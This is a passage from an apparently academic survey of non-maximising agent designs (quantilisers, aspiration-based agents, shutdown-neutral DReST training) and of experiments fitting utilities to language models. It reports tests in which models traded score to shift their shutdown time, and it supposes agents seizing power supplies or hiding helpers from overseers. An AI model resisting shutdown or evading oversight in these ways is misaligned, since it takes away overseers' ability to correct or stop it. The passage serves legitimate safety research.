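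Levine notes that reinforcement learning scores actions with a numerical reward, which gives it an explicit objective that an animal's upbringing lacks. But a trained system often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in settings unlike those of its training. Shard theory offers the explanation that the baby's reward strengthened the thoughts that led to juice, and those thoughts were about juice rather than reward. Whether artificial networks learn in the same way has to be tested on the networks themselves, and researchers have looked for context-dependent goals inside a small network trained to solve mazes.

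The devaluation test can also be used on machines. An experimenter can train a system to obtain something, make that thing worthless, and watch what the system does before any further training. With a rat, the change in value comes from an illness the animal has felt, but a language model may only read that the outcome is now worthless. If the model keeps pursuing the outcome, the experimenter still has to find out whether it was acting from habit or didn't believe the message.

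## Decision rules built to pursue a goal without maximising

An engineer can write a decision rule that omits something a maximiser does, then test how well it works. According to Grace, a maximiser must take every effective opportunity and judge everything by one consistent evaluation. Designers have built rules without each of these requirements. If such a rule works, goal-directed behaviour is possible without the missing part, but the agent may be much less useful, and the rule may not last in a system that can plan far ahead or alter itself.

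### Two kinds of satisficer

Simon described satisficing as something people do, and it is also the obvious way to design a less extreme machine. The word covers two designs. The first sets a threshold for outcomes. It counts a warm room as a success and anything else as a failure, and makes success as likely as it can. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post from 2011, points out that such an agent is still maximising a utility function, only one with an upper limit. The heating controller that valued only warmth, and took over the building's power supply, was an agent of this kind.

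The other design sets a threshold for expected utility. In the post's example, an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine reaches that target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A heating controller that accepts any action with at least a 95% chance of a warm room can run the heater and do nothing more.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a learning rule for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and has a target payoff S. The rule values each option at

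(share of past trials spent on it) × (its average payoff − S)

Suppose the agent has tried option A 30 times, with an average payoff of 0.7, and option B 10 times, with an average of 0.8. If the target is 0.6, A scores 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 and B scores 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the agent stays with A although B has paid better. If the target is 0.9, both options fall short, with A scoring −0.15 and B −0.025, so the agent switches to B. The agent therefore explores when payoffs are below its target and otherwise stays with the option it knows better.

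Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that, under specific conditions, this rule's total expected loss compared with always choosing the best option stays below a finite limit, however long it runs. But the loss depends heavily on the target. If the averages above are the true ones and the target stays at 0.6, the agent can keep choosing A and losing 0.1 per trial forever.

### Quantilisers

A threshold doesn't exclude harmful options. If taking over the power supply also meets the 95% threshold, the satisficing controller may choose it instead. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantiliser to limit how often this can happen. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarises the design, which Taylor presented at a conference in 2016.

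The designer gives a quantiliser a utility function and a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that part at random.

Suppose a caretaker who wants a warm room only runs the heater 70% of the time, runs it and shuts the window 29.99% of the time, and takes over the power supply 0.01% of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser keeps the best tenth of this distribution, which consists of the 0.01% for the power supply and 9.99% for shutting the window. Scaled up to 100%, this means it takes over the power supply 0.1% of the time and shuts the window 99.9% of the time. The quantiliser keeps the room warm on 97.0% of nights, compared with 95.6% for the caretaker and 99.9% for the maximiser.

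The bound on harm follows from this scaling. Cutting the distribution down to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action *a*, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

E[harm | quantiliser] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) c(a) = (1/q) × E[harm | γ]

If the trusted distribution leads to a disaster 0.01% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 leads to one at most 0.1% of the time. With q = 0.01, the limit is 1%.

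The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Imagine 10,000 equally likely plans, one of which crashes the stock market. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser chooses at random among the best 1,000. If the harmful plan is one of them, the quantiliser picks it one time in a thousand, while a maximiser picks it every time if it has the highest score.

Taylor also showed that no rule with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its trusted probability, and that action were the only harmful one, the rule would break the guarantee. The best rule therefore gives the action with the highest expected utility as much probability as this limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantiliser does.

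### What the bound costs

The inequality holds for any property of actions, including success. Suppose a person trying to cure a disease would hit on a working plan one time in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would find such a plan at most one time in 100,000. For it to find one reliably, the designer would have to set q near one in a million, and a disaster could then be up to a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. For the objectives that Grace's critics had in mind, which nobody can yet achieve, a quantiliser is therefore either unlikely to succeed or offers little protection against disaster. It is much better suited to tasks that people often do adequately and occasionally do very well.

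*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, adds that designers who select more strictly may see only improvement until the system suddenly fails. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, because people writing an objective may forget some ways of failing but, as *When to use quantilization* argues, they should account for mistakes they often make themselves. That reason for trust does not apply to a distribution that gives equal weight to everything a machine could do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers that use such a uniform distribution in its analysis of power-seeking.

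Ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges in its summary. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, each of which the trusted person takes independently 1% of the time. The person causes it once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately with q = 0.1 may take each one 10% of the time and so cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is a thousandfold increase in risk instead of a tenfold one.

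Quantilising over whole plans restores the tenfold limit. An engineer could draw 1,000 complete plans from a model of human behaviour, score them, and pick one of the best 100 at random. But this takes a lot of computation if q, the fraction of plans kept, has to be tiny.

### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and collaborators have designed agents that, unlike quantilisers, don't prefer more to less. The user gives such an agent a quantity, such as the number of apples in the house, and an aspiration, which is a target value or range for the expected total. This differs from satisficing, because a satisficer asked for at least 20 apples can still buy every apple in town.

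*Aspiration-based designs*, a series of posts on the project, explains the basic algorithm with a shopping trip. A household robot can walk to the market, where it can buy three or six apples. It can take public transport, which reaches the market in time with probability 2/3. Or it can stay at home. The robot first works out the lowest and highest expected number of apples it could get after each action:

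| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. The robot picks one action that will reach or overshoot the target and one that will reach it or fall short, then chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that give an expected 2.5 apples. For example, it could walk and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home, which gives 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. Or it could take public transport, which can give an expected 2.5 apples by itself. The robot then sets a new aspiration for the situation it ends up in. If it reaches the market, it aims for 3.75 apples by buying three with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it gets there two times in three, the overall expectation is again 2.5. The posts prove that the algorithm always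 hits a feasible target if the world model is correct.

Hitting a target on average isn't enough to make an agent safe. The posts give the example of an agent asked to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give exactly the right average. The algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes by choosing intermediate actions, but it can still end up at the top or bottom of a range, as when it walks to the market and buys as few apples as possible.

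*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than a euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into one score. The user can also set limits on probabilities, so a heating controller could aim for at least a 95% chance of a warm room and at most a 0.1% chance of cutting off the neighbours' power. Running the heater meets both conditions, and the controller could take over the power supply, cutting off the neighbours, on at most one night in a thousand.

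An aspiration can usually be satisfied by many policies, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour safer ones. The agent can prefer actions that resemble a default policy learned from people, or that keep it out of positions where a malfunction could cause disorder in its surroundings. Actions with better safety scores become more probable, but Dima and colleagues advise against simply choosing the best-scoring action, since extreme optimisation of a safety score could also have side effects.

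The guarantee requires a model that lists every possible state and transition, and a world that never returns to an earlier state. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of transitions, which is good for a planning algorithm but helps little when a building with 40 switches has over a trillion possible actions at each step. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that an agent could learn the ranges instead of calculating them, but the guarantee would then depend on how well it had learned them.

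### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's design concerns an agent's opportunities to delay or hasten its own shutdown. Completing more of a task usually takes time, so an agent that ranks all outcomes will often have a reason to stay switched on.

Making the agent indifferent to shutdown doesn't solve this. Thornley, commenting as EJT, considers an agent with complete and transitive preferences that is indifferent between being shut down and carrying out plan A. If the agent is useful, it will prefer some other plan, A+, to A. It must then also prefer A+ to being shut down, and it may act on that preference.

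*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes leaving gaps in the agent's preferences. Under the theorems on rational choice, such gaps need not make the agent exploitable. Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown. The agent can prefer an hour of good work to an hour of bad work, and a day of good work to a day of bad work, but it has no preference between any hour-long trajectory and any day-long one. In practice, it chooses at random between the available lengths and then does the best it can within that length.

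Outside simple test environments, an agent rarely chooses its shutdown time outright. It can only make an early or late shutdown more likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule for such cases called Neutrality+. When two options X and Y leave the same shutdown times possible, the agent takes X if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over all possible lengths l

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at length l. The formula leaves out the probability of each length, so the agent gains nothing by changing those probabilities. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to a person who is certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

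For example, an agent writing a legal summary has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It could spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the summary would then score only 1 or 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximiser writes it. The neutral agent compares the unweighted sums, 3 + 9 = 12 and 1 + 7 = 8, so it doesn't write the script.

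### Training an agent to be neutral

To train such agents, Thornley and collaborators devised the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and in round i its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long games. The constant λ is below 1, k is the number of lengths on offer, and a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length.

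With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that always collects the best coins for its chosen length gets a reward of 1 in the first round. In the second, it gets about 0.95 for repeating the first length and about 1.05 for switching. An agent that could remember its earlier choices would alternate, so the trainers withhold that information. The agent then does best by choosing at random in every round, which gives an average total reward of 2.00 over the two rounds, compared with 1.95 for always choosing the same length. Thornley and collaborators proved that any policy with the highest expected reward over two or more rounds chooses evenly between the lengths and performs as well as possible within each.

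Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using very simple agents in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 they had never seen. The grids were three to five squares across and contained walls, coins and a button that postponed shutdown.

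The agent is scored on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice between lengths. With two lengths, this ranges from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses each equally often. A steady 79–21 split scores about 0.75. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

After 100 million training steps, agents with the ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality, and the DReST agents scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. The DReST agents were also 11% or 17% more useful on the new grids, although they had been less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the DReST agents didn't memorise the training grids because they had to vary their behaviour.

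For language models, the team replaced the maps with written choices. One prompt offers an analysis scoring 5 or 3 if shutdown comes after 50,000 steps, and one scoring 9 or 7 if it comes after 100,000. A neutral model should split its answers between the 5 and the 9. The first results partly reflected the order of the options, so the team reran the experiment with shuffled options, larger models and brief reasoning before each answer. The October 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests on four models after training on 2,048 prompts. On 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task, neutrality rose from at most 0.06 with ordinary training to between 0.65 and 0.88, while usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

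A harder test used choices that had not appeared in training, like the one about the legal summary. A second set offered smaller gains in expected score, from 0.25 to 0.6 points. The figures are the percentage of answers in which the model gave something up to change its shutdown time.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, DReST |
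|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

Added randomness alone seems unlikely to explain DReST's effect on the models. Randomness pulls a rate towards 50%, but the rates for two of the models fell below 50% on the small gains. The models also changed their shutdown time in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved at least one possible score and worsened none, as a neutral agent should. When the change lowered both the expected score and the score at each shutdown time, they made it in only 3% to 8% of answers.

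Even so, all four models gave up score to influence shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. They refused more often when there was less to gain, whereas a neutral agent would refuse regardless of the gain. This pattern would also fit models that still maximise expected score but have acquired a modest aversion to lowering the score at each shutdown time. The models were only answering written questions about shutdown, and no program was about to stop them.

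### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the measure of usefulness leaves out a serious loss. He compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay tax because they'll be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of time it might run before shutdown, but ignores how much more it could do by running longer.

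Suppose a grid offers a coin worth 2 in a short game and a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button for the long game and earns 4. A neutral agent, which chooses each length half the time, earns 3 on average, yet has a perfect usefulness score. If the coin in the long game is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad is right that the loss in coins has no upper limit, but with two lengths and an even split, the agent never loses more than half of what it could have earned. With an even split across ten lengths, only one of which leads to anything valuable, it could lose nine-tenths.

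Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They reply that an agent that preferred the longer game would violate POST and might resist shutdown. Thornley also argues that a deployed agent mostly can't choose when it shuts down, and that an agent can still work well if it takes the chances of shutdown as given. This seems plausible for an assistant that works until its user closes the program. It seems less plausible for a robot that should recharge for ten minutes before a long job, if a flat battery counts as shutdown. Recharging takes up working time, and its main benefit is to delay shutdown. The team plans to measure this kind of usefulness but has not yet done so.

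### Would the rule survive?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* presents the best-known objection to non-maximising designs. A satisficer needs only a plan that is good enough, and building a maximiser or becoming one is often an easy way to meet that standard. If the satisficing controller could install a program that maximised the chance of a warm room, doing so would comfortably meet its 95% threshold.

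"Want" is too strong, since the satisficer has no preference between the maximiser plan and running the heater, which also passes the threshold. It adopts whichever it finds first. But its rule doesn't penalise the maximiser plan, and a difficult task might leave few other acceptable plans.

MIRI replies that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilise. If the trusted person would hand the problem to a maximiser one time in 100,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 10,000, however well the maximiser would perform.

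Quantilising protects against a single drastic step that people rarely take, but less against ordinary steps. Programmers routinely make software search a little harder, so a trusted distribution based on their work would include many such changes. A quantiliser that repeatedly upgraded itself would also face the problem of repeated choices. *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents.

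An agent that wants an exact number of apples has no reason to build a helper that buys as many as possible. It might still build one that maximises the chance of getting that exact number, and this helper would keep acting forever to make sure the target had been met. The design of aspiration-based agents assumes that engineers hard-code the decision rule, so that learning can't change it. It leaves open how to stop an agent from getting someone else to maximise.

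Thornley concedes that POST gives no guarantee here either. If creating a helper improves the results at every possible shutdown time, a neutral agent will create it. But the easiest helper to create is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. A capable helper that wasn't neutral would probably need its own training process, and the agent would then have to work out how to make the helper pursue the agent's goals.

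Thornley adds that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide its helpers in order to avoid shutdown, so people should be able to notice them. This holds only if hiding them has no other benefit. If a website blocked automated helpers that it could detect, for example, hiding them might improve the agent's work no matter when it was shut down, and the neutral agent would then have an ordinary reason to do so.

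### In what sense these agents don't maximise

One can always describe these agents as maximisers, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. The description is fairly natural for a quantiliser, which achieves the highest expected utility of any policy that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. A quantiliser also has a single ranking of all its options, but it doesn't always choose the top one.

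The difference appears once the utility function can depend only on whether the room is warm and whether the neighbours have power. An expected utility maximiser would then shut the window on some nights and take over the supply on others only if the two options had exactly equal expected utility, and the slightest change in the chance of wind would break the tie. The quantiliser would keep taking over the supply on 0.1% of nights as long as the ranking of the options stayed the same.

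A neutral agent fails a similar test for the same reason as someone who can't rank the egg against the album. It won't give up anything, however small, to shift probability between the result of a short trajectory and either of two results of a long one, but it always chooses the better of the two long results. No utility function over these three results fits its choices, although for any fixed shutdown time the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary maximiser would.

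## Choice experiments on language models

Unlike a quantiliser, a language model has no utility function written by its designer. It learns from human text and then from feedback on its answers, and researchers have to infer whatever preferences result. They usually offer the model many choices and check whether a single set of utilities reproduces its selections.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

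For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they repeated each prompt, usually ten times, and presented the options in both orders.

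They converted the results into utilities with a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and that the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

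Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean utility of 2, the kayak has a mean of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The expression in brackets is then 1, and the language model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time. With equal means, it should choose each outcome half the time.

A computer finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on outcomes with similar utilities and outcomes they had compared least often. They then tested the utilities on pairs they had left out of the fit. Unlike the brick's utility function, these utilities can fail the test, because they are assigned only to the described outcomes.

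Some models tended to answer "A", or "B", whichever outcome carried that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders of the outcomes turns this tendency into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averages predicted held-out choices better. But a model that can't rank two outcomes, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, could also produce a 50–50 split. Because the prompt requires a choice, the results can't show whether the model's preferences have gaps.

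### Does consistency grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that larger models were more decisive and that fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes produced a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

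The researchers also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility of individual candidates winning.

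In checks on GPT-4o and its smaller version, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put the questions after long stretches of code. Some of these stable rankings were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives.

In one experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. The choices of larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in people that can lead an agent to reverse its choices as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.2 × the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 next month, which is worth only $917 to it. But it also prefers $1,100 in 13 months, worth $306, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth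 $294. If it still measures delays from the present a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. Every choice in the experiment included an immediate payment, so the results don't show whether the models would reverse their choices in this way.

### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model's fitted utilities are also its goals, it should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals of various species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

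The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry was selected as the best. The two versions of each prompt differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the offers.

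Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the differences. The last column shows how many of the 28 combinations of model and task were ones where the first version won reliably more than half the time.

| First version | Second version | First version's win rate | Reliable wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a high-ranked outcome | Offer of a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
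| Plain instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Offer of a harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | Not applicable |

The 95% confidence interval for the offers' win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the experiment rules out a large average effect but not a small one. These rates exclude ties, and the judges called a tie in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons between high and low offers. The win rate was 57.3% for the tenth of pairs with the largest differences in utility, but it did not rise steadily with the difference across the other pairs.

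Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. In a test on programming problems, they solved 57.7% when offered a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% when offered a low-ranked one and 57.3% when offered nothing. For cost reasons, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models then available.

### Did the models believe the offers?

The models may have doubted the offers. A model has no evidence that the sponsor exists, and the main comparison can't distinguish disbelief from indifference. The instruction to try hard works without any belief about a sponsor, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. The harmful offers are more informative because they show that the models responded to the text of an offer. But developers train models to avoid harmful requests, and that training might make a model write worse whenever it reads about something harmful,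 whether or not it expects the harm to happen.

An expected utility maximiser that valued the prize, and had no reason against writing a better essay, would write one even if it doubted that the sponsor was real. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the sponsor is real, and that a better essay would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the prize is saving 1,000 people, writing the better essay would save one life on average.

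The same maximiser would also do its best for most of the low-ranked prizes, since saving one person is still better than saving nobody. We should therefore expect a win rate near 50% if it makes a full effort for both offers. The other comparisons count against this explanation. The models could write better when told to, but even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not make their work better than when nothing was at stake.

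Training may have outweighed the offers. If it rewarded the model for completing each task to a similar standard, the model's preferences could be real but too weak to change how it writes. Similarly, a conscientious translator might prefer one client's cause to another's and still do equally good work for both.

Writing quality may also be a poor measure of motivation. A person who tries harder can spend another hour on an essay, but a model writing a short piece in one go has fewer ways to put in effort. The instruction to try hard made the failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports, so the instruction may work partly by indicating what kind of text to produce. A test in which the model chooses between two actions would be closer to the questions that produced the utilities.

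### Improving an option

Another way to test fitted utilities is to change the options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and rewrote each in seven versions, from least to most desirable. A set about free speech, for example, might run from harsh censorship to strong legal protection. They kept 100 sets and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. When compared with the same outcome, a better version should be chosen at least as often as a worse one.

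Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never dipped. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model that had been through only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

The test is strict, because one small dip makes the whole sequence fail. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at about 8% of steps. But the test is also lenient, because a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements passes too. This may have raised Opus 4.6's pass rate, since its win rates were unusually flat, with a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of sequences, compared with 77% for the average model.

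Ajayi and colleagues interpret the dips as incoherence, but some could come from gaps in the models' preferences, where a model prefers neither option and a small improvement to one need not change that. Among models without reasoning, 38% of sequences about personal freedom passed, compared with 68% of those about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. Gaps would also be most likely on subjects where people disagree about how to weigh different values.

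The results don't support a simple link between scale and consistency. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, because Mazeika and colleagues measured how well utilities fit a fixed list of outcomes, across a much wider range of models. But small models have since become good at that test too. Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest model in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment whose size is public, had 93.6% of its held-out choices predicted correctly, close to the average for all seven models.

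### Adding an option that nobody should want

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, both in per cent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, the models always favoured it. Their choices were transitive in 86% to 100% of the triples tested, depending on the model.

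Buchanan and Foster then fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means that the model is risk-averse. Every model's β was positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a riskier portfolio has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%, and a safer one has 8% and 15%. At a β of 0.003, the riskier portfolio scores 7.9 and the safer one 7.1. At 0.011, they score −3.1 and 4.8, so two models with these β values would choose different portfolios for the same client.

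However, the strength of these preferences depended on irrelevant details. When both options were the same portfolio, many models put nearly all their probability on one letter, which does no harm because the client gets the same portfolio either way. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between those two, much as a poor patch of food changed the slime moulds' choices.

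For Gemma 4, the most sensitive model, the average score corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. A change of that size could reduce odds of 1,000 to 1 to about 65 to 1, and the model would still almost always make the same choice. At odds of 3 to 1, it could reverse the model's usual choice. The models' rankings were therefore much more stable than the strengths of their preferences, which the Thurstonian method is also meant to measure.

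### Asking for amounts

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether strengths of preference add up. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The results therefore concern the models' judgements of someone else's preferences, not the models' own preferences.

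Suppose a language model estimates that a person would pay at most $260 for one hotel room and $200 for another, and the rooms cost $180 and $150. The first room is then worth $80 more to the person than its price, and the second $50 more. If we ask the model how much the first room's price would have to rise for the person to have no preference between the two, its answer should be $30.

The two methods gave reliably different amounts in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. They favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5%. For every model, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that one set of dollar values explained all its average answers. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

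A forced-choice experiment could miss most of this inconsistency, because a model can rank the rooms consistently while giving amounts that don't add up. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they have already spent. People are also inconsistent about what they would pay, but Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models did worse.

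### Reasoning and emotion

Reasoning before answering seems to affect both how well a utility function fits a model and which function fits. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reasoned before answering obeyed the four axioms of expected utility more often. They then studied how a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, chose between a certain sum and a gamble. It switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger than the certain sum, as a risk-neutral person would. Buchanan and Foster's models, including two larger Qwen3 models, answered immediately and were all averse to risk. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that a fitted attitude to risk may describe a model only in the mode of answering that was tested.

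Emotional prompts changed the choices much more. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when prompted to feel afraid. When prompted to feel angry, it sometimes gambled even if the certain sum was larger than the gamble's average payoff. These prompts lowered its score on the axioms only modestly, so it behaved roughly like an agent with a different, fairly consistent evaluation for each emotion. This resembles shard theory's account of context-dependent values.

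A single evaluation could explain this if it gave weight to following instructions, since a model told to act afraid is following instructions when it refuses to gamble. Tak and colleagues also induced emotions without instructions, by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. The shifts were smaller but mostly in the directions psychologists find in people. Obedience can't explain those shifts, but the intervention alters the system itself, as a drug alters a person, so it doesn't show that the unaltered model lacks a consistent evaluation.

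### From answers to actions

Some evidence connects fitted utilities with behaviour outside the forced-choice format. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If each question had five plausible options, chance would give 20%. Fitted utilities therefore predict open-ended answers, but imperfectly, and hypothetical questions like the one about the fire still ask models about their preferences.

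The internal activity of larger models also contains information about the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict utilities from this activity, and in the largest models its predictions were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it acts.

Changing the preferences gives a more direct test. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, and its agreement with them on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open questions matched the option with its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. The link between its choices on pairs and its open answers mostly remained after training, but it was already weak in this model.

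Zhou and Ackerman describe a study that looks more directly at behaviour, *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), by Slama, Souly and colleagues. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is a choice between outcomes, much like the original questions, while writing a better essay to benefit a charity requires the preference to affect the quality of the writing.

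A fitted utility function summarises the answers a model gives in one format. A good fit shows that those answers are orderly, but not that the same ranking governs the model's choices in every situation, as a global evaluation requires. Researchers have to test that separately for each kind of behaviour, and so far the ranking has predicted what models recommend better than it has predicted how well they perform tasks.

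## Experiments on AI agents at work on a task

When an agent works on a task, the experimenter knows which outcome the agent is supposed to bring about and can check whether it passes up chances to do so. This check isn't possible when a system only answers questions about its preferences. But success alone is a poor measure of how strongly an agent pursues a goal, because an agent can fail through lack of ability as well as lack of effort.

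### Two measures of pursuit

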